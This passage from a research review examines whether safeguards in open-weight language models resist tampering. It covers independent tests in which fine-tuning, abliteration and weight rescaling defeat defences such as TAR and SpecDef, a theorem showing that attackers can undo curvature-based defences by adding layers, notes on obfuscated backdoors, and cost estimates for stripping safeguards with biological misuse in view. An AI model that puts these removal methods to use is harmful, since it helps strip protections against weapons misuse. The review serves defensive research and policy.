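These rates are also the attacker's best case, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the edit worked. An attacker who picked a single variant in advance succeeded against SEAM on 58, 84 and 8 per cent of requests in the three sets, and against TAR on 6, 30 and 40 per cent. Picking ten variants in advance achieved, on average, 85 per cent of the success rate with all the variants. The evidence against SEAM is solid, but TAR's resistance to abliteration could be anywhere from considerable to slight. The TAR model they tested had also lost a lot of ability, scoring 47 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 68 for the unprotected model. Kuo and colleagues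 had trained it themselves, simulating attacks of only 4 to 16 steps during training, while Tamirisa and colleagues used 64.

A second group reached the same conclusion about other models. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Manipulating prompts and removing refusals from the model's internal activity each substantially increased harmful responses. The group recommends that developers test prompts, internal activity and weights before release, because someone with the weights will probably try the easiest method first.

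### Training against one imagined attacker

Casper and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because TAR and several related methods each train against only a narrow class of attacks, and nothing in the training rewards resistance to other kinds. A defence can therefore do very well in its inventors' tests, which resemble the training attacks, and poorly in others.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They evaluated IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and CondNum, four methods designed to stop people from teaching a released model a particular skill. Most of the experiments used image models, and the forbidden skill was usually imitating a particular painter's style. They measured protection as the percentage by which the protected model was worse at the skill than an unprotected model after the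 same training. Zero means the defence did nothing, and a negative figure means the protected model learned the skill better.

Independent testers first repeated the training that the inventors had anticipated, and the defences worked to a degree. IMMA's protection for five painters was between 18 and 24 per cent, and CLAMP's was between 18 and 40. The testers then varied the attacker's data, the training method or the starting weights, and each kind of change weakened the protection for all five painters. Several changes to the data together reduced IMMA's protection for the painter Kelly McKernan from 24 per cent to slightly below zero. The average protection from MIMA, which covers several painters at once, fell from 21 per cent to minus 5 after a change to the training method alone. CLAMP kept 32 of its 37 points for McKernan when the data changed, but lost about half of them when the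 starting weights changed.

An obvious remedy is to train the defence against more attacks. Li and colleagues tried this on a small scale with IMMA, training it on five wordings of the painter's prompt instead of one and then attacking with a wording not used in that training. The extra wordings changed the protection by about a point or less for four of the five painters and made it worse for the fifth. Training against the attacker's actual training setting did not restore the protection either. Five similar prompts cover only a narrow range of attacks, and Casper and colleagues think that training against a wider range of tampering might give more general resistance. They also acknowledge that post-training methods may have fundamental limits.

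Image style is very different from weapons knowledge, so the study is limited evidence about language models. But Li and colleagues found the same weakness in CLAMP on three language models. Their results also agree with the biology table, where how well TAR held up depended on how closely the attack resembled those it was trained against.

### What defenders can reply

Supporters of tamper resistance can accept these findings but object that the tests cover early methods on small models. Researchers published most of the defences in 2024 and 2025, and nearly all the defended models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The TamperBench team attacked two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, and made them at least roughly as harmful as their 8-billion-parameter relatives. But those two had only their makers' ordinary safety training, so the result doesn't show how tamper-resistant versions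 would have done. Supporters are right about this gap in the evidence, but the gap is no reason to expect that larger models would be easier to defend.

Another reply is that the tests assumed a stronger attacker than most real ones. TamperBench gave its attacker full access and 40 attempts at each attack, then reported the most harmful result. An amateur might try once and give up. But the attempts were automated, so they required computing time more than skill, and people who publish altered models can run them on an amateur's behalf.

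The team also tried a much weaker attack, a short fine-tuning run on almost entirely harmless data. Some defences worked well when tuned for that attack. Booster cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR cut another Llama model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability in five cases out of six. Against the full attack, the same defences left harmfulness scores of 0.82 or higher. This is the best independent evidence for tamper resistance so far, but it supports the case for preventing accidents, since the weak attack resembles a company customising a model on its own records without checking every line. The full attack is closer to what someone would do to remove the safeguards on purpose.

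Slowing an attacker can have value even if it doesn't stop one, but the delays that outsiders have measured are too short to deter anyone who has a reason to continue. In the biology table, TAR multiplied the number of steps needed several times over, but the undefended model needed only 10 to 30 steps at most settings. At about two cents a step, 126 steps cost less than $3.

### Newer defences

Researchers have also responded to failed tests by building new defences. Kuo and colleagues proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93 to 49 per cent. It cut the rate from 80 to 64 per cent when added to SEAM, and from 76 to 55 per cent when added to TAR. The Gemma model with ART alone also refused 11 per cent of harmless requests,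 whereas the original refused none.

The results on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model closely fit the diagnosis of narrow rehearsal. ART alone reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99 to 65 per cent but left that of fine-tuning at 77 per cent. TAR and ART together reduced the rate to 43 per cent for fine-tuning and 67 per cent for abliteration. Rehearsing an attack during training seems to protect mainly against that attack, so defenders would have to keep adding attacks to the training, and an attacker would need only one they had left out.

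In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) propose a different approach called BECON. Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights down the slope of an error surface, and a steeper slope usually means more progress per step. Earlier methods tried to slow the attacker by making this surface curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, because training then has to take short steps to stay stable. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the usual proof of this effect only gives an upper limit on how far the attacker still has to go after each step, and the actual distance may be much smaller. They argue that a defender must also flatten the surface around the released weights, so that the slope for harmful text is close to zero and each step achieves little.

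In one test of BECON, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on mostly harmless data. Afterwards, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful replies to 24 per cent of malicious prompts. Uneven curvature alone lowered this to 20 per cent, the plateau alone to 10, and the two together to 4. BECON also helped NPO, one of the unlearning methods in the biology table. After a short attempt to restore the hazardous knowledge, a model with NPO alone scored 51 per cent on WMDP-bio, while a model with NPO and BECON scored 26, about the same as guessing.

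When an attacker trained only on harmful data, BECON's advantage disappeared in longer attacks. After a short attack, 1 per cent of its replies were harmful, against 13 per cent for RepNoise and 43 per cent for TAR. After an attack four times as long, BECON was at 27 per cent and RepNoise at 16 per cent. After one twenty times as long as the first, all three were between 52 and 56 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it", and that its protection may weaken against harmful behaviour unlike the data they trained it on. In other tests, it reduced the model's capabilities less than TAR did, with almost no change in general knowledge and losses of about four points on two reasoning tests. These figures come from BECON's inventors, so the experiment was an independent test of TAR and RepNoise but not of BECON, which has not yet had one.

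### What a recovered score means

None of these researchers measured whether anyone could do harm with an altered model. WMDP-bio is only a proxy, so a model that has regained 60 per cent on it may still be little help in a laboratory. For the same reason, a low score does not prove that a defended model is safe.

The refusal tests have a related problem. TamperBench's automatic grader rewards answers that comply and sound specific and convincing, so fluent but mistaken instructions could score well. When the team removed the limit on how much general ability a model could lose, one Qwen model looked very harmful even though its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent. The limit screens out models this badly damaged, but a model that keeps its general ability may still lack specialist knowledge, and small models may have little dangerous knowledge to give once they stop refusing.

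One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but a failed attack shows only that this attack did not work. As outsiders try more attacks, a defence's measured strength can fall but not rise, so the figure its inventors report is best read as an upper limit. This applies to ART and BECON as much as it did to TAR.

Most of the defences in these tests are academic prototypes that small teams added to finished models. Casper and colleagues suggest running such methods for much longer, or during pretraining, which few outside the large developers can afford. Developers have published little of their own testing. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported an adversarial fine-tuning test before release.

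## What the impossibility results prove and leave open

Independent tests show that particular defences failed, but a better one could still appear. An impossibility result proves that no method in a whole class can give a stated protection under stated assumptions. Rosati and colleagues published one in February 2026, in the paper that introduced SpecDef. It covers only defences that work by slowing an attacker's training, so it does not prove that tamper resistance in general is hopeless.

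### Three claims that sound alike

Almost everyone in the debate, including Casper and colleagues, accepts the informal claim that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard. The claim hardly needs a proof, since someone with unlimited data and computing power could ignore the released weights and train a new model. But it leaves open how much fine-tuning is enough, which might be three dollars' worth or a hundred million dollars' worth.

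Rosati and colleagues' theorem is narrower and more exact. It applies to defences that control the convergence rate, meaning how quickly training reduces a model's errors. An attacker who understands such a defence can restore the normal speed by training a larger version of the same model, and the extra size needed grows only slowly as the defence gets stronger.

A much stronger claim is that no defence can make tampering hard enough to matter. Proving it would settle the dispute, but nobody has, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question. They think that thousands of training steps may take little compute, but they don't conclude that every future defence will be as easy to beat. Neither of the other claims implies this one, because a safeguard that must eventually fail might still take a lot of time and compute to break, and a proof about one mechanism doesn't carry over to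 others. What counts as hard enough also depends on who the attacker is, and no theorem about training can determine that.

### The setting

In the setting that Rosati and colleagues analyse, the developer may alter the model once, just before release. The attacker then trains the weights on examples of unsafe behaviour, hoping to teach the model that behaviour without ruining its other skills. The strength of the defence is the number of training steps the attacker needs.

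Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch or could distil one, which means training a new model on the released model's answers. Huang and colleagues, who proposed the partially protected release, limit their attacker's budget because someone with far greater resources could build or adapt a separate harmful model, so protecting the released one would matter less. The same reasoning applies here. The exclusion means that any positive results for SpecDef hold only against attackers with limited resources. It also makes the theorem stronger, because attackers who could never have built the model themselves can still defeat the defence.

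Rosati and colleagues considered three ways to prolong an attacker's training:

- **Dead ends.** The developer could leave the weights at a point where every small change makes the attacker's errors worse. Such points are rare in large networks, finding them is computationally intractable, and training with some added randomness can escape them.
- **Distance.** The developer could start the attacker a long way from the goal. But a pretrained model's weights are already close to good settings for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push them away did not work.
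- **Curvature.** The developer could make the error surface bend more sharply, so that the attacker has to take smaller steps.

They found only the last of these promising.

### Why curvature slows training

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and the attacker wants to reduce this measure of error:

loss = ½λx² + ½y²

The loss is lowest when both weights are zero, and λ sets how sharply the surface bends in the x direction. Each training step multiplies the slope in each weight's direction by a step size and subtracts the result from that weight. The slope is λx in the x direction and y in the y direction. With a step size of 1/λ, x reaches zero in one step, while y shrinks only to 1 − 1/λ of its previous value at each step.

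When λ is 10, each step leaves 90 per cent of y, so reducing y to 1 per cent of its starting value takes 44 steps. When λ is 1,000, each step leaves 99.9 per cent, and the same reduction takes about 4,600 steps. The attacker can't avoid this by taking much larger steps, because with any step size above 2/λ, x overshoots zero by more each time. Even the best step size only roughly halves the number of steps.

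Real models have billions of weights, but the largest curvature still limits the step size. In the standard guarantee for ordinary gradient descent, the number of steps grows with the square of that curvature, so a hundredfold increase in curvature multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by 10,000. For the best method of this type on a simple bowl-shaped surface, the number grows with the square root, so the same increase multiplies it by 10. As Nguyen and colleagues pointed out when they proposed BECON, guarantees of this kind don't prove that fewer steps would fail, although the count in the two-weight example is exact.

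In practice, many large language models also fail to learn when the learning rate is below about one in a million, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If a developer can raise the curvature until the largest stable learning rate is below that level, ordinary training stops working.

The attacker's task is no harder, though. If the attacker sets u = √λ x and trains u and y instead, the loss becomes ½u² + ½y², and training with a step size of 1 reaches the minimum in one step for any λ. This change of variables keeps every model available and leaves its error unchanged. The slowness came from how the developer scaled the weights, so anyone who can rescale them can remove it.

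### What SpecDef does to a model

A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. Rosati and colleagues prove that if a matrix in the network lines up well enough with its neighbours, the largest curvature of the loss can't fall below a quantity that grows with that matrix's largest stretch. SpecDef multiplies the largest stretches of a few matrices by a number α and adds a layer after each matrix that shrinks the result by the same factor.

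For a layer with a single weight, SpecDef might replace "multiply by 3" with "multiply by 30,000, then by 0.0001". The layer still multiplies by 3 overall, but during training, a tiny change to the 0.0001 shifts that overall multiplier by 30,000 times as much. The developer runs this procedure once. It took under 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. Treating every layer roughly doubles the model's size.

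SpecDef works well against attackers who don't try to undo the rescaling. Rosati and colleagues applied it to five layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through ELM unlearning. With α at 10,000, the model's WMDP-bio score stayed near 20 per cent at all five attack settings, while with ELM alone it rose above 60. On the 20-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed between 193 and 580 steps without SpecDef, and with it every run broke down within about ten. Three training methods designed to cope with uneven curvature also failed to defeat SpecDef. Training with Muon, the most successful of them, still broke the model once α reached 100,000. Even with α at a billion, scores on four general tests moved by a point or less.

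However, SpecDef usually counts as resisting in the tables because the model collapses during training. Rosati and colleagues stop a run when the model's error on ordinary text has doubled and count that as a success for the defense, since a ruined model is no use to an attacker.

Setting α too low could make a model easier to corrupt than the original. In a separate test of harmful fine-tuning at the gentlest setting, the undefended model took 293 steps to pass the harmfulness threshold. With α at 1,000, the runs ended after 33 steps on average, with a mean harmfulness score of 0.67, although at least one of the three had collapsed. Rosati and colleagues expected some acceleration because SpecDef increases the slopes as well as the curvature, so an attacker whose steps stay stable moves faster.

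### The theorem

In the first part of their two-part proof, Rosati and colleagues show that only the weight matrices can supply unlimited curvature. A network's inputs have a maximum size, and the fixed functions between its layers have limited slopes, so neither can add more than a constant amount. A defence that needs arbitrarily high curvature must therefore put it in the weights, where the attacker can change it.

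They then calculate how many layers the change requires. Suppose a network has n matrices, and M is the largest stretch of any of them. By adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, the attacker can reduce the largest stretch to the k-th root of M without changing the model's answers. The attacker spreads one huge stretch over several moderate ones, which reverses what SpecDef did.

If M is a million, one extra layer per matrix reduces the largest stretch to 1,000, two reduce it to 100, and five reduce it to 10. A network with 30 such matrices would need at most 150 extra layers to reach 10. If the developer raises M to a million million, the attacker needs 11 extra layers per matrix instead of 5. Each tenfold increase in M requires only one more layer per matrix, so the theorem counts against defences that rely on raising α.

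Rosati and colleagues checked this on one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how many training steps the model took to score about 60 per cent on WMDP-bio. "Collapse" means training broke the model.

| Layers added by the attacker | No SpecDef | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| 1 | 80 | 130 | Collapse | Collapse |
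| 2 | 30 | 80 | 100 | Collapse |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Three extra layers defeated a billionfold rescaling. Undoing the defence takes more added parameters when the developer has protected the whole network, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply together. Rosati and colleagues tested this on a 360-million-parameter model that would normally lose its refusals after ten steps of training. SpecDef enlarged it to 876 million parameters. Undoing the defence then required a model about 4 times larger again when α was 100,000, 6 times larger at 1 million and 10 times larger at 10 million.

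They report that memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. They give these figures for the tenfold case, but the accompanying total of 4.99 billion parameters is closer to six times 876 million. Either way, a good home graphics card has enough memory, and a hundred steps would take about 12 minutes instead of about 5.

The attack would be less trivial on a larger model. If the same ratios held, a fully protected 8-billion-parameter model would grow to between 60 and 200 billion parameters during the attack, so the attacker would have to rent machines. Nobody has tested this. Rosati and colleagues lacked the computing power to treat more than one layer of the Llama model, and they found that adding layers everywhere in the small model could make training unstable. They also acknowledge that an attacker could merge SpecDef's paired layers back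 together, which may be much easier. They didn't try to disguise the pairs, because the theorem would apply to a disguised version too.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- **The attacker** has the weights, knows that the developer has manipulated the curvature, and can pay to train a larger model, but can't train an equivalent one from scratch or distil one.
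- **The defender** acts once, before release, and slows training by raising the curvature while leaving the model's answers essentially unchanged.
- **The network** alternates weight matrices with fixed functions whose slopes and curvature are limited. Rosati and colleagues argue that the other parts of modern language models also fit under mild conditions, and that exceptions would need a "very exotic architecture".
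- **The data** has a maximum size, which is true of any finite dataset.

Of these assumptions, the attacker's knowledge is the least realistic for an ordinary misuser. But one published method makes every copy of the model vulnerable, so the assumption is reasonable for any model that stays in use for long.

The proof that curvature must come from the weights also applies only to defences that can raise curvature without limit. This part of the theorem would not rule out a fixed slowdown, say tenfold, that a developer might get from an unusual choice of fixed functions. But the gain would be small. At two cents a step, a tenfold slowdown would raise the cost of attacking the undefended model to about $6 at most, at all but the gentlest setting in the earlier biology comparison.

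### Whether TAR and data filtering are covered

In the main text, Rosati and colleagues write that their attack applies to any safety method that maximises the time an attacker needs to converge. Taken literally, that would include TAR. But in their appendix, they measured the weights of models defended with TAR, RepNoise, RMU and other methods and found stretches much like those of the original model, never above about 15. These methods don't slow training by raising curvature, and they conclude that the framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". The appendix is the better guide, since the theorem concerns defences that leave a model's answers unchanged, and TAR changes them.

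These methods are still vulnerable, even though the theorem doesn't cover them. Rosati and colleagues suggest that the methods work by leaving the weights where the error surface is nearly flat for harmful data, so each training step achieves little. To test this, they attacked the defended models by applying SpecDef mildly, with α = 10. The rescaling left the models' answers unchanged but made the surface around them steeper.

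All seven defences that Rosati and colleagues tested this way had previously kept the model below 60 per cent on WMDP-bio for the full 510 steps. After the rescaling, RMU lasted 23 steps, RepNoise 26, TAR 70 and GradDiff 196. The rescaling also made the undefended model faster to train, cutting its time from 100 steps to 20. Compared with that 20, RMU and RepNoise added almost nothing, while TAR still made the attacker take three or four times as many steps. TAR's runs also ended at an average score of only 51 per cent, because at least one of them collapsed. The paper's claim that the defences "consistently fail" under this attack is therefore a little too strong for TAR. The paper did not test BECON, which deliberately relies on a flat surface and so may be vulnerable to the same attack.

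The theorem does not cover data filtering, because a filtered model has learned from different text and computes something different, rather than being a rewritten version of an existing model. Some of its measured resistance may still depend on the form of its weights. The heavily filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues did not reach 60 per cent when Rosati and colleagues attacked it at one standard setting, but it did so in about 200 steps when they changed how the training examples were grouped. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information before release can't by itself guarantee slow recovery.

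### Dead end or change of method

A sceptic can use these results to make a strong case against the whole field. The theorem rules out defences that raise curvature. Defences that work in other ways, such as TAR, have done badly in independent tests, and most of them lost their advantage when someone merely rewrote the weights. The remaining options, cryptography and special hardware, restrict what people can do with a model and so give up much of the point of publishing it. A funder who accepts this case would stop paying for tamper resistance.

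But only the part about curvature is proven. The rest is based on a track record, which can change. The theorem is a good reason to stop developing curvature control as protection against determined attackers, but not to stop work on methods whose protection doesn't depend on how the weights are written down. Rosati and colleagues agree, and recommend cryptographic methods and "architectural interventions", meaning changes to the model's structure. They also still see a use for curvature in settings without an adversary. They suggested confining the effect to particular kinds of data so that harmless training could proceed, and Rosati and others published a follow-up paper on that idea in July 2026.

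The theorem also suggests an easy test for new proposals. Before claiming that their defence slows attackers, developers could rewrite the model in several ways that leave its answers unchanged and measure how fast each version learns. If the protection disappears, it came only from how the model was written. This would add to the tests described in the previous section, which mostly varied the attacker's data and settings.

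Casper and colleagues discuss two of the approaches that would not depend on slowing the training of freely editable weights. In hardware locking, a model runs only on approved secure chips, which smaller organisations may not be able to afford. With homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with data it can't read, a developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only party able to prepare inputs for it. Current homomorphic encryption systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, around a hundred times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models in most of these experiments. Casper and colleagues say neither approach is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently, but they see both as possible intermediate stages before a full release.

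*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for ordinary circuits, then a procedure also exists for obfuscating neural networks. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a powerful cryptographic tool that scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. In principle, a developer might hide a safeguard this way, so that someone with the weights could run the model without finding the part to remove. But the theorem shows only that such a procedure would exist, not that it would be practical to run on a large model. The paper is also a warning, since it uses obfuscation to hide backdoors, and a user couldn't tell a hidden safeguard from a hidden backdoor. Rosati and colleagues note that an attacker can distil a model from its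 answers without altering its weights, a gap in their own work that obfuscation would not obviously close.

Structural changes preserve more openness. Huang and colleagues' partially protected release is one example, although they have not tested how hard the protected part is to remove. Most earlier defences tried to preserve refusals, but *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether someone could teach a released model a forbidden capability from fresh data while the model remains useful for ordinary work.

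*Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes a defence that lets attackers remove a model's refusals but tries to make the result worthless. The released model still refuses and performs normally, but once someone strips the refusals, its hazardous answers contain more fatal flaws. Rewriting the weights wouldn't correct these flaws, because the errors are in the model's answers. The paper's main claim does not cover attackers who can get correct values elsewhere, and it excludes fine-tuning on verified hazardous material altogether. The defence would work best against people who can't check the answers, and they are the people supporters of partial protection most want to stop. Casper and colleagues list several problems with the related idea of planting false beliefs in a model, including poor generalisation and unwanted effects on other knowledge.

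These alternatives show that researchers have other mechanisms to try, but none refutes the theorem. Each either protects against fewer attackers than "tamper resistance" suggests or requires users to accept a less open model.

### No proven minimum cost

Every successful attack puts an upper limit on the resources needed to circumvent a defence. A lower limit is much harder to establish because it requires proving that no attack in some broad family could succeed with fewer. In February 2026 Rosati and colleagues wrote that no existing method of resisting training had a theoretical guarantee. Their guarantees for SpecDef hold only when nobody tries to undo it.

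Their October paper sets out what a floor would require. It defines a certificate as a minimum number of training steps that holds for every attack in a stated family. A certificate against a single attack is easier to obtain but shows little. TAR's good result at the gentlest setting in the biology comparison was a measurement of this limited kind. If the family includes attackers who rewrite the model first, the minimum has to hold for the version that learns fastest. The proof would also have to bound the attacker's progress throughout training, because slopes and curvature change along the way and measuring them at release isn't enough. Even then, the certificate would be a number of steps, and converting it to money would require adding the cost of any preparation.

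The lack of an unconditional security proof doesn't by itself rule out useful tamper resistance. The ciphers that protect bank transfers have no such proof either, and people trust them because skilled attackers have tried to break them for decades and failed. Tamper resistance doesn't yet have that kind of evidence. In May 2026 researchers were still publishing explanations of why it fails, including *A Few Steps Further* (2026), on why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

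## The argument that falling costs defeat tamper resistance

No one has proven a minimum cost for removing a safeguard, so the figures have to come from experiments and estimates. The Effective Altruism Forum essay, written in 2026 about biological misuse, uses one such estimate to argue that the cost is already low and will keep falling. According to the essay, the best published safeguard had withstood only about $200 worth of fine-tuning, computing gets cheaper every year, and AI agents are replacing the skill that tampering used to require. No safeguard can escape this trend permanently, because an attacker can always train a new model instead.

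### The $200 estimate

The figure is the approximate computing cost alone of 10,000 fine-tuning steps on 300 million tokens of text. O'Brien and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter filtered models withstood that much fine-tuning.

The models were still resistant when the run ended, which suggests that undoing the filter costs more than $200. Other evidence suggests that it costs less. Rosati and colleagues needed only about 200 steps in an attack on a heavily filtered model, which would cost $4 at two cents a step, though the price per step would vary with its size.

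### How fast the cost falls

The author takes two rates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.4 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, they make training a model to that level about 4.2 times cheaper each year. The author treats 1.4 as a minimum and 4.2 as uncertain, because algorithms tend to improve in jumps.

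Suppose a developer wants the safeguard to cost more than $10,000 to remove for three years after release. The cost of removing it today must then be:

cost today = $10,000 × (yearly rate)³

At the slow rate this is about $27,000, or 137 times the $200 estimate. At the fast rate it is about $740,000, or about 3,700 times the estimate (the essay rounds the figure to $700,000). If the safeguard did not improve, the $200 would fall to about $73 in three years at the slow rate and to less than $3 at the fast rate.

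By the same arithmetic, if a new method makes removing a safeguard ten times as expensive, the cost takes 6.8 years to fall back to its previous level at the slow rate, but only 1.6 years at the fast rate. Casper (2025), in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimated that curating training data increases tamper resistance roughly tenfold. Depending on the rate, a gain of that size could last long enough to build other defences, or it could disappear before a government finishes drafting a law.

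The fast rate may overstate how quickly removal gets cheaper. Epoch's figure for algorithms describes training a new model, when the developer can change the architecture, data and method. Someone who tampers with a released model has to keep its architecture and can use only some algorithmic improvements. But attack methods also improve, and can do so suddenly. If the drop from 10,000 steps to 200 on filtered models came from a better choice of settings, one experiment cut the cost of removal as much as eleven years of falling hardware prices would.

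### The cost of training a new model

No safeguard can deter someone who can afford to retrain the model from scratch, and the cost of retraining is falling too. The essay's example is Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters that was trained on DNA sequences for an estimated $10 million. At the slow rate, training such a model would still cost more than $100,000 in thirteen years. At the fast rate, the cost would drop below $100,000 in a little over three years and below $10,000 in a little under five, slightly sooner than the essay's figures of about four and six. At that rate, even a perfect safeguard on a model of this size would stop deterring someone with $10,000 within five years. If researchers took two years to invent the safeguard, it would deter them for less than three.

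*AI Biorisk*, an article in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a similar argument against rules that cover only the leading developers. For example, it notes that roughly a year after OpenAI released GPT-3.5, the French company Mistral released an open model that matched it on standard tests with about a quarter as many parameters.

Present safeguards are far below this ceiling, so it matters more for future ones. The essay also suggests that the real limit is probably lower than the full cost of training, since an attacker needs only the text relevant to the misuse and can skip the rest of the training data.

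### Whether larger models are harder to alter

The $200 estimate is for a small model, and the models that matter most for biological risk may be much larger. The essay's author therefore asks how the cost would have to grow with size, using this formula:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

C₀ is the known cost of breaking a safeguard on a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the cost on a model with N parameters. The exponent k describes how fast the cost grows with model size. Breaking the safeguard on a model with ten times as many parameters costs ten times as much if k is 1, a hundred times as much if k is 2, and only about three times as much if k is 0.5.

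The simplest guess is that k is 1, because each token costs roughly ten times as much to process on a model ten times larger. It would exceed 1 only if the larger model also needed more fine-tuning. If C₀ is $200, N₀ is 7 billion and N is 700 billion, a cost of $27,000 implies a k of about 1.07, and a cost of $740,000 implies about 1.78. At $27,000, the attacker would need about 1.4 times as many tokens as on the small model. At $740,000, they would need 37 times as many, or about 11 billion tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text.

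The table shows how the required k changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | k needed at 1.4× a year | k needed at 4.2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 1.78 |
| Model has 70 billion parameters | 2.14 | 3.57 |
| Model has 7 trillion parameters | 0.71 | 1.19 |
| Cost at 7 billion is $4 | 1.92 | 2.63 |
| Cost at 7 billion is $1,000 | 0.72 | 1.43 |
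| Cost at 7 billion is $10,000 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Attacker has $100,000 | 1.57 | 2.28 |
| Protection lasts one year | 0.92 | 1.16 |

The largest open models now have trillions of parameters. At that size, a safeguard could meet the target at the slow rate even if its cost grew more slowly than model size. For a model close to Evo 2's size, a safeguard probably can't meet the target at either rate unless its starting cost is much higher.

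The author knew of no measured value of k for any safeguard or type of model, though a group was working on one for protein models. Measuring k means building the same safeguard into models of several sizes and attacking each one. Most teams that propose defences test them at only one or two sizes, and data filtering requires a separate pretraining run for each size. The author feared that k might be below 1 for many safeguards, because larger models need fewer examples to learn and may reconstruct missing knowledge from related material.

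In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) have since reported measurements on small models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained models of four sizes after filtering out the most strongly medical documents. Their own method, DETER, also interrupts this training at every fiftieth step to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took. The last column is an estimate of k from the smallest and largest models, assuming the cost per token grows in proportion to model size.

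| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Filtering, then RMU unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 1.8 |

Document filtering behaved as the essay's author had feared, with larger models needing slightly less fine-tuning to undo it. This counts against the essay's target, because the $200 estimate also comes from models whose developers filtered whole documents. DETER's k is almost exactly what the target requires at the fast rate, but combining it with the $200 figure is a mistake, because undoing DETER on the largest model would cost about 20 cents at the essay's price per token. If the cost grew from there with a k of 1.8, it would reach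 only about $20,000 at 700 billion parameters, short of both targets. That projection also goes nearly 700 times beyond the largest model tested. The 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning were about 0.01 per cent of the text used in the model's original training, so even DETER was far below the retraining ceiling.

There are other reasons to be careful with these values of k. For the largest model, Glarou and Jaggi weakened DETER's suppression and filtered more tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with the smaller ones. Attacks on larger models also had a higher target, because the safeguarded model had to match an unfiltered one, and larger unfiltered models have more medical knowledge. Someone who needs a fixed amount of dangerous knowledge could stop earlier, which would make k smaller. On medical question sets, DETER's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest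 attacks.

Rathi and Radford found a more encouraging trend in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), where filtering a subject out of the training data held larger models back more in that subject. When they removed individual tokens, their largest model performed in medicine as if it had been trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to about a thirtyfold reduction. These results measure how little the models learned, and teaching them the subject afterwards could still be cheap. But the results weaken the worry that larger models will fill the gaps from related material, at least during pretraining.

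### Skill, data and laboratory work

If computing were the only cost, $200 would deter few people with a serious purpose. Not knowing how to fine-tune a model or what to train it on might deter many more. The essay's author considers this barrier fragile because AI companies are trying to build systems that can do machine-learning research themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that coding agents have already matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology.

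Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. *How real is AI enabled biology*, an article in the student newspaper Felix, reports that a person who was not a biologist, working with an AI agent, restored the missing capability in one weekend. This is a second-hand account, and improving a model's handling of such sequences is still a long way from producing a working pathogen. But if the account is right, neither a lack of biological training nor a lack of suitable data stopped this person.

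Data could be a bigger obstacle for other capabilities. Medical papers are easy to download in bulk, but the practical knowledge of a specialist laboratory may not be written down anywhere.

Labour could change the estimate more than any assumption about computing. Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert needs 100 hours at $100 an hour to assemble the data and get the fine-tuning to work. The total cost is then $10,200 instead of $200, which already meets the essay's threshold on the day of release. If an AI agent can do the same work overnight, nearly all of that protection disappears, possibly much faster than hardware prices fall. A forecast based only on computing costs leaves out both the initial labour cost and its possible rapid fall.

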